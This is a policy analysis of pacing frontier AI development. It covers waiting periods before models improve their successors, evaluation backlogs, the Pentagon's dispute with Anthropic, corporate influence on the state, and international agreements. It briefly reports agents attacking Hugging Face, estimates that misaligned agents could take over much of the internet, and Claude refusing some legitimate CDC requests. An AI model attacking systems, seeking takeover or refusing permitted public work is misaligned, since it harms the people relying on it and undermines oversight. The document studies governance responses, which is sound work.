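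Companies may also change their behaviour as they approach a trigger. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before the halt, trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. An AI developer might likewise rush to start a training run before a limit applied. A rule that also covered runs already under way would remove that incentive.

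A false alarm in the stock market usually halts trading for only 15 minutes. An automatic AI measure, such as a short delay before a company uses a new model for research, should also be temporary and do little harm if triggered by mistake. Permanent measures need human judgement, because a measurement error would otherwise do lasting damage.

### Time to build and time to check

Governments could also require every frontier company to publish how much time passes between one frontier model and the next, including models it uses only internally, and how long independent examiners need to test a model and report on it.

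For serious questions, checking AI models already seems to take longer than developing them. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon. Its study of the speed-up at Anthropic took eleven weeks, while some companies finish a new model every month or two.

If a company finishes a model every eight weeks and one team spends eleven weeks checking each, then after a year the company has finished six models and the team has checked four. The backlog keeps growing unless the company slows down or the team adds staff.

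Publishing how long companies take to build AI systems and how long examiners take to check them would let a legislature see when oversight is falling behind, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The legislature could also require a company to wait for the examiners before starting the next stage whenever checking takes longer than building.

The clocks would be easy to distort. A company could keep improving one model and claim it had built nothing new, and examiners under pressure could shorten their tests. The rules would have to define a new model by its abilities as well as its name, and set the minimum that each check must cover.

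### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Staff would study the model during this time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The proposal limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. If each model must wait 60 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most six generations a year, even if AI shortens the building stage to almost nothing. A 90-day wait allows four. The limit has the most effect when it is most needed, because the wait adds little when each model takes many months to build but makes up most of the cycle once building takes days.

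In Luuk's simulations, adding delays for permission to digital research cut the advantage of a very capable system over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The capable system wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission became a much larger share of its total time.

Anthropic now waits 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, before letting a new frontier model work on improving future models, and it may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year. Fourteen days is about enough time for METR to measure one time horizon, but not to study the speed-up, which took it eleven weeks and would fit within the proposed 60 to 90 days.

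The company also postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay and that it helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence that a few extra weeks can be useful.

A waiting period does not limit how much better each new model is, and older models can still be used to develop the next one during the wait. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The exemption is sensible, but a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable, so someone at Anthropic has to check how the company uses the model.

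### Amodei's plan and its rejection of a pause

The waiting period is part of a wider plan. Amodei wrote in September that the case for slowing down had changed because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In his view, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Under the September plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping export controls.

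In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them as follows:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release.
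2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. New frontier models would face the waiting period before they could help to build their successors.
5. The government could block training or use when a model's abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

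Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now because today's models can teach them much more.

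The fifth principle comes closer to a pause than Amodei's language suggests. If safeguards failed to catch up, the government could keep blocking the next model for years. In practice, pacing would then differ from a conditional pause in where officials set the limits and who decides that a safeguard is good enough.

Other supporters of pacing want something milder. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop the tools to slow automated AI development. One signatory, Dean Ball, said the slowdown would be temporary and progress would still be much faster than today's, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Such pacing would prevent the most extreme acceleration, but a two-year legislative process would still be too slow. Fist and Khan favour taking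 steps now that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

### Replies to the plan

Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts its rules would be strong enough. The big companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's second principle would let the government block a model, which partly addresses this concern, but officials would still need a standard for deciding when to block one.

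Mowshowitz also challenges the case against a pause, arguing that the fear of authoritarian states getting ahead applies to a pause by one company or country, so Amodei should say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. He adds that Amodei doesn't explain why companies can build advanced AI safely, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. That criticism is strong because, in METR's view, Anthropic's low-risk finding rested mainly on the limits of what its models could do.

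Some want to go further now. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, a view Mother Jones describes as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. Representative Casar responded to the November essay by renewing the call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

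Critics on the other side distrust the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, said Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed aligning the officials who would control a kill switch. Le Pogam also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. The first objection applies less to a fixed waiting period than to a power to block any model, because a waiting period leaves officials little to decide.

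Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call for pacing but expected research to continue, with companies holding back new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but companies would still use AI to develop better AI, and outsiders would see less of it.

President Trump has opposed strict rules, arguing that they could slow American progress and let China catch up, InfoCom reported. Amodei proposes tighter export controls in response, to give American companies a larger lead and more room for caution. He puts the current lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Two 90-day waits would use up half or all of that lead if development stopped completely, but it would not, because staff and older models would keep working. Chinese officials also have reason to doubt the plan,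 which would have them cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep their companies behind.

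## How private control of AI affects state power

A government may have the information, legal power and technical means to stop an AI system and still hesitate because it relies on the company that makes the system. The speed limits and blocking powers that Amodei and others propose would have to constrain companies that supply the military and employ most AI experts.

State sovereignty is the ability to make final decisions within a territory and enforce them. Companies can influence the state by affecting what officials know, want or can afford, while officials still decide. For example, a minister might drop a bill after talking to lobbyists. Companies can also displace the state by making decisions that no legislature, court or agency can overturn. This would happen if the bill became law and a company could ignore it without consequence.

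### What the companies know

Officials can get basic facts about AI models wrong, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. The government later backed away from Michael's claim.

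The Pentagon had therefore taken a severe measure against an American company partly because it misunderstood how the product worked, and the company corrected the mistake during a lawsuit. The Pentagon does have its own expertise. It and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but the official record behind the decision did not discuss those tests.

Public bodies and independent evaluators also struggle to compete for staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and that its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Karpf argues that an examiner who does similar work for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at the company. This is plausible but untested, since embedded evaluators only started work at Anthropic in October.

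### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military planned strikes with the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and which ran Claude. Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

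Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The military kept using Claude because the order allowed up to six months to phase it out. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

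Other parts of the government stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to stop using it. The time an institution needs to replace a supplier is a rough measure of its dependence.

The government also soon returned to using Anthropic's models. In April, only weeks after officials had called the company a security risk, news reports cited by the court said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

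Heavy use of such systems can also weaken control within the state. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Only the military could answer that, and it had not released its findings by late November.

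Palantir says responsibility for strikes always remains with the military. According to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, the Deputy Defense Secretary wrote in March that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in the military's plans. So the Pentagon was removing one supplier's model while tying itself more closely to Palantir, whose platform the model ran on.

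### The dispute over permitted uses

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when it asked the company to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

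At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

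Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally named it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
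| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Practical effect | Blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors shun Anthropic | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

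The appeals judges worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

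Anthropic cannot access a model once it is installed, but it decides during training what the model will refuse to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A private company's design choice had blocked public work, apparently by accident.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

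The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that companies and the state can influence each other, but not that companies have displaced the state. Anthropic could withhold its agreement, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A judge limited what the government could do to Anthropic, and courts are part of the state.

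### Money and lobbying

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Construction has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses generate.

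AI developers have also made long commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A more recent headline in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has $750 billion in cloud liabilities and had $16 billion in sales in the first half of the year. The liabilities equal about 23 years of sales at that rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast.

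A government that halted the training of stronger models would also threaten cloud providers, landlords and lenders, who would all have reason to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments may depend on these companies for investment and taxes. Their claim that the money "will not let the companies slow down" is too strong, since Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by about two months while preparing to sell shares to the public, though a halt lasting years would put far more strain on its contracts.

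The government's own purchases give it little leverage compared with its ability to shut a company out of the wider defence industry. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. At its 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic earns that much in a little over two days. Anthropic told the courts that being shut out of the wider defence industry could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

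Companies also spend money on politics. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and cites the political action committee Leading the Future. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. Barnett also warns that companies could use their own systems to sway public opinion. In one documented case, an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site intended to discredit critics.

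AI companies influence the state by lobbying, but the state still makes the decisions. The companies also do not all want the same thing. The heads of several companies have called for slower development, and Anthropic has asked Congress to create powers that could be used against its own models.

### Companies that help write the rules

For *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (2025), Carvão, Atir and Ancheva interviewed 49 industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff and analysed 150 AI bills from the previous US Congress. They concluded that the private sector was setting the agenda and drafting its own guidelines. Some industry figures privately admitted that voluntary commitments were not enough.

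Anthropic's draft bill, the shared scale for rating jailbreaks and the White House Accord, whose signatories choose their own auditors, all followed in 2026.

Officials need technical help, so a company's involvement does not prove that it has captured the process. A better test is whether the company's draft differs from other proposals in ways that favour the company. Anthropic's bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would make the Commerce Secretary go to a judge first. There are good arguments for involving a judge, but the rule would benefit Anthropic whether or not it was wise.

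Carvão and colleagues suggest preventing capture by rotating the leadership of the bodies that set AI standards and dividing oversight among agencies, civil society groups and independent auditors. Rotation stops one company from dominating, but it does less to counter interests that the companies share, such as keeping audit costs low, because industry would still help set the standards.

### Who controls the companies

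Anthropic's 26 October filing to sell shares to the public shows how few people can control a company expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public investors share the remaining 49.9%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the LLC's share, so four of them can decide most questions that come before shareholders.

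The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, though it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Because of the trust's power, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent oversight. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

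In the filing, the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable projects for the public benefit. Founders who don't have to please shareholders could accept a safety pause more easily. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the suspicion that they want control to get rich.

Anthropic's "Founder LLC" arrangement still leaves outsiders with little say if the founders and trustees are wrong. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* cites Meta as a warning. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. When shareholders cannot change a company's course, the law has to provide the pressure.

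Private voting control does not stop a state from enforcing a law. If anything, it makes clear who is responsible, because a regulator knows which people to question.

### Dependence outside government

The more hospitals, banks and households rely on AI, the more a government stands to lose by switching it off. Barnett expects this dependence to grow as AI spreads through the economy and the military, and as people come to use it for companionship. Hopes of medical breakthroughs could also create support for continued development, whether or not the breakthroughs arrive.

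If a government takes a model offline, its users lose a service that day, but if it halts only the training of new models, users keep the services they have and the losses fall mainly on investors and on people who would have benefited from later models. Public dependence on AI is therefore a strong argument against sudden shutdowns and a much weaker one against limits on training.

Public opinion can also turn against the companies. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht compares AI with nuclear power, which governments strongly backed until accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged public confidence. Leicht sees a similar danger for AI companies that ally themselves with one political party, since the other may treat them as opponents when it returns to power. People who lose work may also organise. American dockworkers blocked the automation of ports despite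 the economic case for it.

Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress will soon test that prediction when it decides whether to take up the proposed bans and shutdown powers again.

### What the state can still do

The June order and the controls on chip exports show that the state can still give the companies binding orders.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is using its existing powers to investigate AI companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The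 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Unlike embedded evaluation, a subpoena does not depend on the company's continued consent. The FTC can also look at internal documents that no evaluator requested. But its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising users a safeguard that does not work. A company that honestly described a dangerous model might not violate the ban on such practices. Even this limited power has some force, since Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

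The state can also punish companies, sometimes too easily. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that letting the Pentagon's designation stand would allow any administration "to punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before completing the formal determination. They also warned that companies will stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

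Companies come closest to displacing the state over AI models that they use only internally. They decide what to train and how to use it, and no US official has a power designed to stop them. Congress could create one, so the companies hold this authority only because it has not acted. But if lobbying delayed a law until someone had published a dangerous model's weights, no later law could recall the model, and the companies' influence would have displaced the state's control over it.

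### Concentration and diffusion

Concentration has advantages for a government that wants to control AI. Barnett calls the narrow chip supply chain a "governance asset". Having only a few AI companies also helps, because if thousands of organisations could run a dangerous model, officials would have to make every one comply.

As more parties hold a dangerous model, it quickly becomes harder to get all of them to obey an order to stop. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose each holder obeys with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n holders obey is then pⁿ.

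| Number of holders (n) | Chance that each obeys (p) | Chance that all obey |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |

In the last row, five companies that had become powerful enough to refuse one order in five would be slightly harder to stop than 100 small holders that almost always obeyed. Concentration helps the state only as long as it can still make the companies comply. The number of holders matters less when the state does not need complete obedience. For example, stopping most development may be enough if the aim is to slow it for a few months.

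Some measures that make AI easier to control also make private companies stronger. For example, Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards renting compute would also bring more business to the largest cloud companies. One of them, Amazon, already had enough access to officials to prompt the June order.

Carvão and colleagues warn that the cost of building large models could leave a few companies dominant and increase their influence over policy. They cite DeepSeek as a challenge to the assumption that only the richest laboratories can compete, but they expect overall costs to remain high.

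Governments can favour concentration in some parts of the AI industry and competition in others. Inspection is easier when there are few data centres and chip factories. When several model developers compete, no single one is indispensable, which is why the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. Taking over a company, a step with its own dangers, would also be easier if a substitute could keep services running. But more developers also means more companies racing to release new models and more places from which models could be stolen.

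### Who should set the pace

Karpf argues that the leaders of AI companies should not decide how fast AI develops. Karpf considers Amodei's concern genuine but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also thinks that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that hindered it.

Karpf also disputes the comparison with banking. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without those powers, Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from Enron and approved its misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Karpf endorses the view of Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, that the agency could do much more under existing law.

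Part of this criticism is now out of date. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but in November Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. The FTC has since confirmed its investigation. Karpf's central point still holds, because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has an interest in where the limits are set, however sincere its leaders are. That is a reason for legislators to hear the company's evidence but write the limits themselves.

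The opposite argument is that private companies can restrain a government that goes too far. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, perhaps nobody outside the department would have known that its contracts allowed any mass surveillance the law did not forbid. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that invoking national security does not give officials "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

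Trump and Hegseth replied that an elected president, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. That is a strong democratic argument about who should have the final say. It is a weaker defence of what they did, because voters and courts can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, and the government changed its account of its reasons during the lawsuit.

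Anthropic's refusal was also a weak restraint in practice. The company had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see how the military used Claude. Strikes planned with Claude's help went ahead the day after Trump banned it, and OpenAI took a Pentagon contract. The refusal did bring the disagreement into public view and before two courts. A statute limiting AI surveillance would bind every supplier and remain in force even if Anthropic's founders changed their minds. Until Congress passes one, the protection depends on contract terms that the Pentagon now tells its AI suppliers to remove.

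## States without leading AI companies, and agreements between states

The US government could take Anthropic's models offline in June because Anthropic is an American company whose managers answer to American courts. Most democracies have no such company. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, cites a count of 59 of the most advanced models for the United States, 35 for China and two for Europe, including Britain.

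A government without a leading AI company cannot stop a company abroad from training a model it considers dangerous, and a foreign government can take away a model that its own hospitals and firms rely on. The June order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*), and Washington restored access after negotiating with the company. When the Commerce Department partly relaxed the order on 26 June, it cleared American institutions first.

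### Rules for the home market

Any state can regulate what companies sell within its borders. The EU has the strongest powers of this kind. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, said that the EU had asked providers of advanced models for safety information in its first enforcement actions under the AI Act, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*. A company that wants customers in the EU's 27 countries has good reason to answer. A small country acting alone has less bargaining power, because the company could leave its market.

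Market rules do little about a model that stays abroad. If Europe banned a model, its maker could still use it in California to develop the next one, and criminals elsewhere could still use it against Europeans. In late November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not established who was responsible.

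Britain relies more on expertise than on law. Its AI Security Institute can test models before release, but only if companies provide them. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Britain could make testing a condition of sale, but the company might then launch later in Britain, or not at all.

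### Chipmaking machines as leverage

A government that withheld the Dutch company ASML's machines could in principle slow AI development everywhere, including in the United States, because no other company makes them.

Casteels doubts that Europe could use this power against Washington. EU law leaves export controls to national governments, so the Dutch government would decide. The machine's light source comes from San Diego, and the US Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control products made abroad with American technology. ASML earns less than 1% of its revenue in Europe. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China in 2019 and 2023, both times in line with American policy.

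The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would increase the pressure by giving the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. If they failed, the United States would extend its rule to any machine containing even one American component. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the bill, which Congress is adding to its annual defence bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

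Casteels makes a strong case that the Netherlands would lose an open confrontation. The Dutch would do better by bargaining, because the United States wants their help keeping chipmaking machines from China and they can ask for something in return. Even a successful embargo would work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they already had. Withholding new ones would limit future computing power without stopping any existing model.

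### The European strategy

In September 2026 a group of economists, former officials and AI researchers published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the paper's senior council, which includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led the editing. No company, government or EU institution paid for the work, and not every contributor endorses all of it.

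The group argues that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI and warns that without it, Europe risks having "no meaningful control" over how the technology affects its citizens. Europe could build its own models or secure access to foreign ones. The strategy concentrates on foreign models because a European frontier project would cost so much.

Under a proposal described in Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), Europe would commit €100 billion to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030, and would try to attract €1.5 trillion in private investment. Governments would also include AI threats in their crisis plans. Willing member states would form an alliance to exploit Europe's position in the chip supply chain, with ASML's machines as the main asset, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate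 and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

To triple its share, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity, because the world total is growing too. It would need six times its present capacity if the total doubled by 2030, and twelve times if the total quadrupled. Schnitzer estimates that the data centres would need another 45 gigawatts of power, according to trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*.

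Data centres on European soil would give Europe bargaining power, since Washington would hesitate to cut off sites that its own companies needed. They would not guarantee access. The June order covered every destination abroad, so an American company running Claude Fable 5 in Frankfurt would have needed the same licence as one running it in Virginia for a customer in France. Local data centres would also give Europeans some power to stop development, because their governments could inspect the buildings or cut off their electricity.

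*Ökonomen warnen vor Marginalisierung Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* describes a proposal by a group of economists for Europe to lead the market in AI hardware whose security and use outsiders can verify. Such hardware could host foreign models and help check whether states were keeping future agreements. Rival powers might accept equipment from a third party more readily than from each other.

Other plans would have states build models together. In a paper presented by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), Bengio and several research institutes proposed that countries pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent. A joint project could give its members a model that no foreign government could withdraw. If the project reached the frontier, though, any agreement to slow AI development would have to cover one more developer.

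Halting AI development within Europe alone would achieve little, because little frontier development happens there. Germany's digital ministry has rejected the idea as unworkable.

### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and the UN call

In November 2026 France, Britain and the UN Secretary-General each tried to start a wider agreement.

| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact | UN Secretary-General's call |
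|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed on 9 November | Planned | Made on 23 November |
| Parties | Governments and AI companies that chose to sign | G20 members, if they agree | All countries, if they agree |
| Main content | Outside testing, incident alerts and ways to interrupt models | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit | A global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight |
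| Deadline | None | G20 summit, 27–28 November 2027 | Within a year |

Developers that signed the Paris Call agreed to disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts test them, and set up ways to interrupt the models. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories will also publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database.

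The signatories of Macron's Paris Call included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States sent its Treasury Secretary to the meeting but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The Call requires outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Each company would also control the means of interrupting its own models, so a government worried about a model would have to ask the company to interrupt it.

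Burnham announced the plan for a Manchester Compact on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for it. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

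According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), Burnham has pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied. The comparison is imperfect because every G20 member had banks to regulate, whereas the United States and China host nearly all frontier AI developers. If those two did not apply any agreed standards, the other members could do little beyond regulating their own markets.

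The United States has rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI, the Deccan Herald reported in 2025. Burnham's model avoids this objection because national governments would do the enforcing. But the G20's existing text on AI, the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), begins with productivity and economic growth, so a safety agreement would be a change of direction.

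The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. If the trend METR measured continued, public models would by the time of the summit complete tasks about ten times as long as those they can complete today.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a similar deadline, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN would give a say to countries that belong to neither the G20 nor the Paris group, but it would have trouble enforcing any agreement because the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council resolutions.

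### Why states fear slowing alone

None of these initiatives would limit how fast anyone trains new models. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a race in which each country, acting in good faith, moves faster than any of them thinks wise. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world safer.

A simple calculation shows how inspection could change this. **The values are invented.** Suppose each of two rival states values a world in which both hold back at 6 and an open race at 2. A state that secretly continues while the other holds back gains a lead worth 10. If inspectors detect the cheating with probability d, the race resumes and the cheating state gets only 2. Cheating is therefore worth

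10 × (1 − d) + 2 × d = 10 − 8d

At d = 50%, this equals 6, the value of holding back. Inspections that catch more than half of all cheating would make compliance the better choice. The required detection rate depends heavily on the value of a secret lead:

| Value of a secret lead | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 86% |

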